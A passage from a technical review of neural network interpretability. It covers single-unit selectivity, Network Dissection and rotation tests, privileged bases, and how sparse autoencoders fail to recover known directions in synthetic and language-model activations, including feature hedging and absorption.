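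The simulation shows that those recordings don't imply a distributed code. It doesn't show that the monkeys' code was localist, and Page accepts that either theory would be hard to confirm with recordings.

Page's definition also requires that a unit's maximal activation serve to signal a particular face to the rest of the system. Without this clause, units that had learned nothing could qualify. If 1,000 units respond at random to 110 faces, there is about a 99% chance that every face produces the maximal response of at least one unit. So on Page's account, as on Plaut and McClelland's, a localist claim requires evidence of what the unit does in the network, not just of its selectivity.

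### Matching image units to labelled concepts

With photographs, labels can partly take the place of known source factors. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined several labelled datasets into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. A unit in a convolutional network produces a map of activations across the image, so the researchers could compare where the unit is active with where the concept appears:

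1. Run the network on all the images and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labels and mark the area above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either marked or labelled, with both areas added up over the images. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
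4. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

The cutoff of 0.04 is low. If the marked and labelled areas are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means that only 7.7% of each area overlaps the other. Some units score much higher, such as a train detector on the project's website with an IoU of 0.29, or about 45% overlap under the same assumption. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

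Human raters checked the labels. They found 194 of the 256 units interpretable in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. For these units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few suitable labels for simple visual patterns.

Many of the detectors matched concepts that were not training targets. AlexNet learned to classify scenes such as kitchens and coasts, but one of its units detected lamps. Detecting lamps can help the network recognise a scene, and Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the task requires. Consistent with this, a network that learned to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, since its inputs contained no colour.

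### The rotation test

If interpretable concepts lay along most directions in a layer, finding some along the neurons' axes would be unremarkable. Bau and colleagues tested this with a random rotation Q of AlexNet's 256 units. Where a is the list of original activations, the rotated activations are

r = Qa, and a later layer can recover a as Qᵀr.

The rotation therefore loses no information, just as the sum-and-difference code lost none about colour and shape. But 80% fewer distinct concepts had a detector in the rotated layer. Partial rotations produced smaller drops. These results contradict an earlier claim that single units are no more interpretable than random combinations of units.

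Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained to classify scenes from Places365 and the other to classify objects from ImageNet. The number of detectors fell in both. They also confirmed that a network can use the rotated activations. When they kept the lower layers of the Places365 network fixed and retrained the upper ones, accuracy reached 51.9% without a rotation and 51.7% with one.

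The test compares neurons with random directions, so it shows that the neurons' axes are better than typical ones, but not that they are the best available. It also doesn't show that each concept has only one unit, because the score counts each concept once, however many units match it.

Training choices changed the number of detectors but barely affected accuracy. AlexNet trained without dropout had fewer object detectors but more texture detectors, which partly agrees with the results from the small networks. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer to 768 units produced many more distinct detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

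Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and variance during training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes the axes easier to rotate during training, although rescaling units separately doesn't itself mix them. Their conjecture can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet, a deeper network that uses batch normalization throughout, had the most detectors of any architecture tested.

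### Why the neurons' axes can be special

A basis is privileged if something about the network makes its axes different from other directions. A network that only takes weighted sums has no privileged basis, since later weights can compensate for any rotation, as in the first section. Elhage and colleagues explain that an activation function can make a basis privileged.

Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If two units receive the values (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the network first changes axes by converting the values to their sum and difference, each divided by √2, it gets (0, 1.41). ReLU leaves these values unchanged, and converting them back gives (1, −1). Rotating the activations before a ReLU therefore changes what the network computes. The rotation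 test avoids this problem because it rotates the activations after the ReLU.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this explanation with an experiment. When networks used activation functions that favoured a different set of axes, their activations clustered around those axes instead of the neurons' own. The neurons' axes are therefore special because of the activation functions researchers usually choose. The independent noise in a VAE's units also favours certain axes, but it does so through the training objective.

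An activation function doesn't always have this effect. If a ReLU unit's input is positive for every example, the function leaves it unchanged, and the unit behaves as if it were in a linear layer. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if a task is hard enough to make a layer use the nonlinearity on all of its axes, two networks whose adjacent layers are equivalent up to a linear transformation must also match in their axes. The theory therefore predicts that hard tasks make the neurons' axes more meaningful.

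The evidence for a single correct set of axes is weaker. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) randomly rotated a layer and tested whether further training of the later layers could undo the effect. It concludes that the basis matters, but that a network can reach a given accuracy without any particular basis. A privileged axis also doesn't have to match a concept that people have a word for. The activation function can lead training to treat single units differently from mixtures of units, but it doesn't determine what each unit will represent.

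### Neurons compared with learned directions

Unlike a random rotation, dictionary learning fits its directions to the data, so that a few of them can rebuild each activation pattern. *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared such directions with neurons by asking people to judge both. The latest version, from March 2026, covers two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, with 16,835 responses from 481 participants.

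In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it. They then had to decide which of two other images belonged with the first group, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. If the unit responds to one clear visual pattern, the choice should be easy.

The researchers started with 80 neurons from throughout ResNet50. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, used non-negative matrix factorisation to learn a dictionary of ten directions from those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

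The 2024 version tested ResNet50 alone, in three experiments:

| Images shown | Correct, neurons | Correct, directions | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.8% | 83.5% | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| Photographs, with similar categories in both groups | 76.2% | 85.1% | 2.5 | < 0.001 |
| Photographs and synthetic images | 74.1% | 80.0% | 1.5 | 0.01 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer for directions with those for neurons, allowing for differences between participants and between units. Learned directions had a modest but consistent advantage, which was larger in deeper layers. Participants still scored well above chance on neurons, so the results don't conflict with the rotation test. Neurons can be clearer than random directions but less clear than directions fitted to the data.

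If a neuron's strongest images all show fish and its weakest all show dogs, participants can answer correctly without knowing what the neuron responds to. The second experiment addressed this problem by using weak images from categories similar to those of the strong images. The measured gap between neurons and directions was larger, at 8.9 percentage points instead of 4.7, but the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and the categories were often only loosely matched.

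The way the researchers chose the directions also limits what can be concluded from the result. They took each direction from the images that most excited one neuron, so they compared the neuron with its most common component and didn't test the other nine directions. In the latest version, Colin and colleagues explain that choosing at random might have selected noise, while choosing by importance to the network would have favoured the directions. These reasons are sensible, but the result still doesn't describe a typical direction in a dictionary for the whole layer.

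The researchers also found that removing a direction reduced the network's score for an image more than removing a neuron did, except in the earliest group of layers. Part of this difference is probably because one of ten directions that together approximate a layer's activations will usually account for more activity than one of several hundred neurons. Deeper layers of ResNet50 have more neurons, which could help explain why the difference grew with depth.

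Colin and colleagues describe their score as a loose proxy for interpretability. It measures whether a set of images looks coherent, and a participant can group the images correctly without being able to say what they have in common. The title contrasts local and distributed representations, but a learned direction is distributed across neurons and is still a single unit within the dictionary, which people read by itself. The study is therefore evidence that learned directions are a better set of axes than neurons. It doesn't show that people find it easier to read many units at once.

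### What a selective unit leaves open

A unit can be selective for a category and still miss most of it. A unit that responded only to the fronts of buses would give few false alarms but miss every bus seen from behind. The IoU cutoff allows for such a unit, whereas Gale and colleagues' criterion would disqualify it for a single missed pattern. Even a unit that picks out every member of a class may be one of several that do so, or the class may also be readable from a combination of unselective units.

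Selectivity also doesn't measure a unit's outgoing connections. A unit could separate a class perfectly, but if all its outgoing weights were zero, removing it would change nothing. Researchers have to intervene on a unit to find out whether the network depends on it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) removes one unit at a time and records both the largest drop in accuracy for any single class and the drop in overall accuracy.

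*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) tested a scene classifier by removing units from a layer of 512. Removing the four units most important for ski resorts lowered accuracy at recognising ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The network relied heavily on a small group of units to recognise ski resorts, but that group included more than the top four.

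Those units were chosen for their importance, which selectivity predicts poorly. Martin removed units from trained networks and found that a unit's selectivity for a class was only weakly associated with its importance for that class. A unit was rarely most important for the class it was most selective for.

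## Sparse autoencoders tested on a known dictionary

The small classifiers in the last section had hundreds of hidden units for only ten classes, so each class could have had its own unit. A network in superposition stores more factors than it has units, so the factors can't each have their own. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for separating the factors again, and several recent studies tested them on artificial activations whose true directions were known. The SAEs often reconstructed the activations well without finding those directions.

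### Five factors in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to draw. It compresses n factors x into m activations h, and then rebuilds the factors:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that stores one factor. A factor is 0 with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each factor's importance.

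With five factors and two activations, the network stored more factors as they became sparser. When they were dense, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity (S = 0.8), it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which uses the same network as a test case, also describes directions that form regular polygons.

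Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and non-neighbouring corners are 144 degrees apart. For directions of length 1, the overlaps are the cosines of these angles, 0.31 and −0.81. If factor 1 lies along the first unit's axis, that unit also responds to the other four factors. No rotation can fix this, because two axes can't line up with five directions.

Now suppose that factor 1 is active at full strength and the others are off. The dot products of h with the five directions are

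1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

ReLU removes the negative numbers, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones. That leaves 0.69 for factor 1. If the directions are 1.2 times as long and the bias is −0.45, the output is exactly right, with 1 for factor 1 and 0 for the rest. A factor at half strength comes back as 0.28 instead of 0.5.

The scheme fails when certain pairs of factors are active together. For example, the directions of factors 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of factor 2, so no decoder could tell that pair from factor 2 alone at 0.62 strength. But two or more factors are active on only 8% of inputs if each is active 10% of the time, compared with 81% if each is active half of the time.

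Elhage and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula for the loss of a similar network without the ReLU, where Iᵢ is the importance of factor i and Wᵢ is its direction:

L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)².

The sum on the left falls as the network stores more factors. The sum on the right, called interference, rises when their directions overlap. A purely linear network never lowers its total loss by storing more factors than it has dimensions. With a ReLU, negative overlaps add no loss when only one factor is active, which is usually the case when factors are sparse. Larger spaces can also hold more factors with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat polygons are partly specific to the toy network.

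### How a sparse autoencoder works

The toy network's last layer can recover the factors because training compared its output with x. An SAE receives only the activations h. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

a = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec.

Each entry of a is a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. The columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², and either a penalty or the function σ keeps most latents at zero. The average number of active latents per input is called L0.

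On the pentagon, a perfect SAE would have five latents, each pointing to a different corner. The network's two numbers each mix all five factors, and the SAE would convert them into five numbers, usually with at most one above zero. The SAE's code would be localist for the factors, although the network's code would still be distributed.

The main designs differ in how they limit the active latents.

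| Design | Which latents are active |
|---|---|
| Standard (L1) | All with a positive value, but a penalty on the sum of activations pushes them towards zero |
| TopK | The k largest for each input |
| BatchTopK | The b × k largest across a batch of b inputs, so k is only an average |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold, with a penalty that controls how many pass it |
| Matryoshka | Usually as in BatchTopK, but the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on must each rebuild the input by themselves |
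| Matching pursuit | k latents chosen one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over |

The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. The Matryoshka design biases the early latents toward representing common, general factors.

### Three tests with known directions

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, but one can build test data from known directions. This involves choosing a direction dᵢ for every factor, drawing strengths cᵢ that are mostly zero, and computing h = Σ cᵢdᵢ. After training the SAE only on h, one can compare its directions with the true ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match.

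*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is the largest of these tests. It has 16,384 factors in 768 dimensions, with about 34 factors active at a time. Base frequencies range from 0.05% to 40% of inputs. About two thirds of the factors belong to trees, in which a factor can be active only when its more general parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. The factors are also weakly correlated. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than there are factors.

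Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent as a detector for its best-matching factor using F1, which combines precision (how often the factor is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the factor is present). The Matryoshka design had the highest F1, peaking at about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit reconstructed best but had poor F1 scores. Raising L0 improved recall and lowered precision.

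Logistic regression probes trained with labels reached an F1 of 0.974. This score isn't exactly comparable to the SAE score, because the probes covered the 4,096 most frequent factors with a threshold tuned for each, while the SAE score averages over latents, whichever factors they match. Still, the probe results show that a weighted sum of the activations can identify these factors almost perfectly, so the SAEs missed information that was easy to recover with labels.

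Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) removed several of these difficulties in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Their 3,200 factors were independent, their SAEs had 3,200 latents, and they set L0 to 20, the true average number of active factors. The activations had only 100 dimensions. They counted a factor as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the factor's direction.

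When all factors were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 factors. BatchTopK recovered 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although these three designs each explained about 67% of the variance. When frequencies were uneven, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the factors and the others recovered 7 to 9%.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a smaller test, with 256 factors in 64 dimensions and the standard L1 design. Some factors formed parent-child pairs in which the child could be active only when its parent was. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs in ten settings and counted an SAE as successful only if every factor had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. None succeeded, and only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches (0.42%) occurred, even though reconstruction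 was nearly perfect.

Plascencia also looked for latents that merged two factors, as theory predicts for nested pairs, and found none. The typical latent pointed partly towards a factor without matching it. The median factor's best cosine similarity with any latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. Chance would give about 0.37, so the SAEs had learned something about the factors' directions.

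Doubling the number of updates in the best setting with 256 latents raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. A further 3,300 SAEs, trained on the small batches usual in practice, also failed to recover the full dictionary, although 1,100 of them couldn't have succeeded because they had only 128 latents. Doubling the latents from 256 to 512 helped most, but raised the share of matched factors only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

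### Why the learned directions go wrong

Reconstruction error gives little weight to rare factors. Leaving a factor out adds error roughly equal to its frequency times its average squared strength. In Korznikov and colleagues' uneven test, the frequencies range from about 6% to 0.0003%, so omitting the most common factor can add 20,000 times as much error as omitting the rarest. The most frequent 8% of factors account for about 55% of total activity, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. Almost all the recovered factors were frequent ones.

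Correlation between factors causes a different problem if the dictionary is too narrow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs with a single latent and two perpendicular factors, f₁ and f₂. In one case, f₁ appears alone on 30% of inputs and together with f₂ on another 10%, and f₂ never appears alone. The latent learns a mixture of f₁ and some of f₂ instead of f₁ alone.

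But that isn't the direction with the lowest error. Let the latent point along cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂, and let the encoder use the same direction as the decoder. The average squared length that it recovers is

0.3 cos²θ + 0.1(cos θ + sin θ)²,

out of a total of 0.5. With θ = 0, the latent is exactly f₁ and the remaining error is 0.10. The best angle is about 17 degrees, which gives an error of 0.07 and a cosine of 0.29 with f₂. Training on reconstruction therefore rewards a mixed latent, and this is what Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. When the factors tend to avoid each other, the latent acquires a negative share of f₂ instead. When they are independent, the latent matches f₁, but the decoder's bias absorbs the average of f₂.

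A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent hedging in the nested case, because f₂ appears only when the latent is already active. Adding a second latent removes the hedging, but a wider dictionary worsens feature absorption, another distortion in which a specific latent suppresses a general one. The Matryoshka design reduces absorption but hedges more, because its first few latents form a very narrow SAE.

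To look for hedging in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues took trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2b, added 64 latents to each and continued training. If the old latents had been mixing in factors that the new ones took over, the old latents' directions should shift along those of the new latents. They shifted more along these directions than along random ones. The effect was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536.

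An SAE can learn incorrect latents if its L0 is too low, even when its dictionary is wide enough. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used five perpendicular factors, two of them active on average. One factor was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four factors each included some of the factor correlated with them all, even though the SAE had started from the correct dictionary. When an SAE can't use a latent for every active factor, it reduces the reconstruction error by adding correlated factors to the latents it does use.

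They then tried 50 correlated factors, with 11 active on average. An L0 of 5 distorted every latent. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but left many latents correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had 4.88. Researchers often compare designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here they would choose the wrong dictionary by doing so. The researchers also proved that, when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error.

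Many latents ended up wrong when L0 started too low and was raised to 11 during training, but starting too high and lowering it worked. In these toy tests, the average overlap between the latents' directions was lowest at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this overlap as a guide on Gemma-2-2b and concluded that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

### Why the tests disagree

None of these causes can explain why three designs failed in Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency test, where the factors were also independent, the dictionary was wide enough, and L0 was correct. The set-ups differ in other important ways.

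| | *SynthSAEBench* | *Sanity Checks* | *Diffuse Phase* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 3,200 in 100 | 256 in 64 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 | 128, 256 or 512 |
| Active factors per input | About 34 | 20 | 4 to 8 |
| Relations between factors | Trees and correlations | None | None, or nested pairs |
| Typical overlap with the closest other factor | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
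| Measure of success | Average scores | Cosine above 0.8 | Every cosine at least 0.95 |

The overlaps in the two smaller tests are estimates for random directions, using the same formula that gives 0.15 for *SynthSAEBench*.

Suppose an encoder had the true directions and took dot products with them. Its output for an inactive factor would be the sum of many small overlaps instead of 0. Relative to the output for a typical active factor, this noise has a standard deviation of roughly √(active factors / dimensions), which is 0.21 in *SynthSAEBench* and 0.45 in *Sanity Checks*. In *SynthSAEBench*, almost no inactive factor would produce as large an output as a typical active one. In *Sanity Checks*, more than 50 would, compared with the 20 factors that are active. An SAE with a perfect dictionary would therefore often turn on the wrong latents, so reconstruction would only weakly favor the correct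 directions.

In Plascencia's test, the learned codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Roughly 75 to 125 latents were active per input, more than the 64 dimensions of the activations. With so many latents available, almost any well-spread dictionary can rebuild an input accurately, and only the L1 penalty favours the true directions. The density counts even minute activations, so it may overstate how many latents mattered. Plascencia's strict criterion also makes the failure look more complete, but a cutoff of 0.8 would still have shown a failure, because the median cosine was below that in every setting.

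TopK's success is harder to explain. In the equal-frequency test, the number of active factors varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A limit of exactly 20 is therefore wrong for most inputs, and BatchTopK, which requires 20 only on average, should fit the data better. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is plausible, since TopK and BatchTopK differ mainly in whether the limit applies to each input. But the researchers did not test whether other training settings would have made the failed designs work.

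Such settings can change the ranking. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the four designs on *SynthSAEBench* data with k = 20, the average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. TopK also came first and Matryoshka last with k = 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka the best of their five designs on the same data, but they had not tested TopK, and they had trained the Matryoshka SAEs with an extra loss that revives unused latents.

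Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's advantage an artefact of the simplified setting, because it didn't carry over to a real language model. But their result on *SynthSAEBench*, which has correlations, trees and uneven frequencies, suggests that the advantage isn't confined to the simplest data. On the real model, they could only compare TopK with random baselines on standard benchmarks. If they are right that those benchmarks can't detect whether an SAE has found the true directions, the comparison doesn't show that TopK failed to find them.

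### Random baselines on real models

Korznikov and colleagues tested the benchmarks by training SAEs in which some parts stayed random. One baseline kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values. A "soft-frozen" baseline let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. Another fixed the encoder's weights and trained only the thresholds and the decoder.

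The table shows results for BatchTopK at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment; guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
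|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model also wrote descriptions of latents, and a second model used them to predict when each latent would be active. The second model's accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With so many latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a good probing score is weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept during training.

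No single baseline matched the fully trained SAEs on every measure. The claim in the paper's summary that the baselines match them is too strong, because it relies on the best baseline for each measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

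The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because its directions can move far enough to partly match true factors. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true factor perpendicular to that point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with the factor. The researchers calculate that a given factor has a negligible chance of lying within the allowed region around any starting point, but this doesn't rule out partial matches. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31, lowered the variance explained to 0.69 but the editing score only to 0.68. The random-decoder baseline is a cleaner control, and it came close on probing but not on editing or reconstruction.

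In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Chanin repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared three measures with the known answers in *SynthSAEBench*. That comparison included a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and activations of the first 4,096 factors.

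Two measures failed badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, and checks whether removing latents removes the bias. At its usual setting, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, SCR scores had a correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether removing latents damages the probe for one class and spares the others. At its usual setting, TPP scores had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the directions matched. With 50 or more latents removed, TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained.

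Probing did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for factors the SAE could recover. But with 16 latents per probe, accuracy on single factors exceeded 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their mean correlation coefficient (MCC), computed here from cosines between directions, ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing with 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable measure overall.

Chanin also estimated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. For the five-dataset probe with one latent, the threshold was 0.035, slightly more than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the table above. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds, which reduces noise, but a close result on this measure may partly reflect its low precision.

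### The SAE or the assumption

An SAE may give poor results on a real model because it learns poorly or because the model's activations are not sums of sparse directions. In *SynthSAEBench*, the activations are sums of sparse directions by construction, and the SAEs still fall short. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso place the bottleneck in the SAE's design and training. The benchmark also reproduces several patterns known from real models, including the gap between SAEs and supervised probes, and Matryoshka SAEs' good probing but poor reconstruction.

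This is strong evidence that the SAEs' own flaws are enough to cause such failures. Part of the shortfall comes from the deliberately narrow dictionary, since 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 factors separately. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard that as part of the problem to solve, because researchers can't simply make an SAE for a real model wide enough. Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency test shows that narrowness isn't the only flaw. TopK's success on the same test shows that not every SAE fails when the assumption holds.

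These tests can't show that the assumption holds in real models. An SAE could have all the flaws described here and also be trained on activations with a different structure. For instance, some factors fill a plane instead of a line, as in the transformers trained on five hidden processes that a later section describes. An SAE would have to cover such a plane with several latents, none of which would match the factor on its own. The random baselines can't show whether the assumption holds either, because a trained SAE could score close to a random one whether the SAE is flawed or the assumption is false.

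Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest building artificial activations according to other theories of representation and comparing how SAEs train on these and on real language model activations. If activations built from planes or curved surfaces matched the real training behaviour better than sums of directions did, that would count against the assumption that real activations are sums of directions. The patterns that *SynthSAEBench* reproduces so far fit this assumption, but nobody has shown that the alternatives would fit them worse.

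## First-letter latents in language models

The true directions in a real language model are unknown, but some source factors, such as the first letter of a word, are easy to look up. The model receives each token (a word or piece of a word) as a code number, not as a string of letters, so it has to learn spelling from its training text.

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used first letters to test SAEs. They mostly studied Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They also trained their own SAEs on two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

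Each prompt contained a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. The researchers recorded the activations at that word and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing. Using the probes as the reference, they picked the latent for each letter whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually only one or two latents were at all close.

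None of the SAEs had letter latents as accurate as the probes. As in the synthetic tests, a low L0 gave high precision but low recall, and a high L0 gave the opposite.

### Why the S latent misses "short"

In one SAE from layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085 activated instead, and it responded to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

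The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 was about five times as active as latent 6510 normally is, so it added about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 normally does. Chanin and colleagues then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. On "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed only the S component from its direction, it no longer had a significant effect. The model's answer for this word therefore depended on the S component inside the "short" latent. They call this "feature absorption".

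The training objective rewards absorption. Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. A word such as "sand" contributes g, and "short" contributes g + w. (The direction for "sand" itself is left out for simplicity.)

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the general latent | g | g |
| Direction of the specific latent | w | w + g |
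| Active on "sand" | General | General |
| Active on "short" | General and specific | Specific only |
| Reconstruction of "short" | g + w | g + w |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but the one with absorption uses one fewer latent for "short". Its encoder turns the general latent off by subtracting w, which makes the latent's input on "short" 1 − 1 = 0.

Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE can move gradually from one solution to the other. If δ is the degree of absorption, the general latent's activation on "short" is 1 − δ, and the specific latent's direction is w + δg. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)g + w + δg = g + w for every δ from 0 to 1, while the average total activation is

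P("short") × (2 − δ) + P(other S words).

This falls steadily as δ rises, so a sparsity penalty favours full absorption. The proof lets the specific latent's direction grow longer, although SAEs usually fix its length at 1. With the length fixed, the specific latent needs an activation of 1.41 at full absorption. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but the total for "short" falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1.

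Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a small experiment. They trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular factors, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the factors were independent, the SAE learned all four. When one of the rare factors appeared only with the common one, the common factor's latent stopped responding to inputs containing both, so it missed a fifth of the common factor's occurrences. If the common factor's strength varied, its latent sometimes stayed weakly active on these inputs, at 0.22 instead of 1. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty, because using one fewer latent for one factor leaves a latent that can help reconstruct another.

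### How common absorption is

To count cases in real models, Chanin and colleagues used a deliberately strict rule:

1. Start with the best latent for the letter and add others as long as each one raises the F1 of a probe on the chosen latents by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that all these latents miss but the full probe classifies correctly.
3. For each such word, estimate how much the model's answer depends on each latent.
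4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the full probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, and it varied a lot between letters.

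The rule probably undercounts absorption. It ignores words for which several latents share the letter's direction or the letter latent is still weakly active. It also can't detect absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write the answer, so changing latents at the original word has little effect.

### Splitting one factor among several latents

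Absorption is different from feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower latents in a larger one. In a layer 0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for words starting with capital "L". Using both instead of one raised the probe's F1 by about 0.08. For the letter N, a second latent added less than 0.01, so they did not count N as split.

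A factor split between two latents is still easy to read, since a word starts with L if either latent is active. With absorption, reading the factor would require finding every latent for a specific word that contains part of the letter's direction. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most, which doesn't reveal the inputs it misses.

These gaps may also affect attempts to edit the model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off one letter's latent and switching on another's. The edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not check whether it had occurred on the words where the edit failed.

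### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

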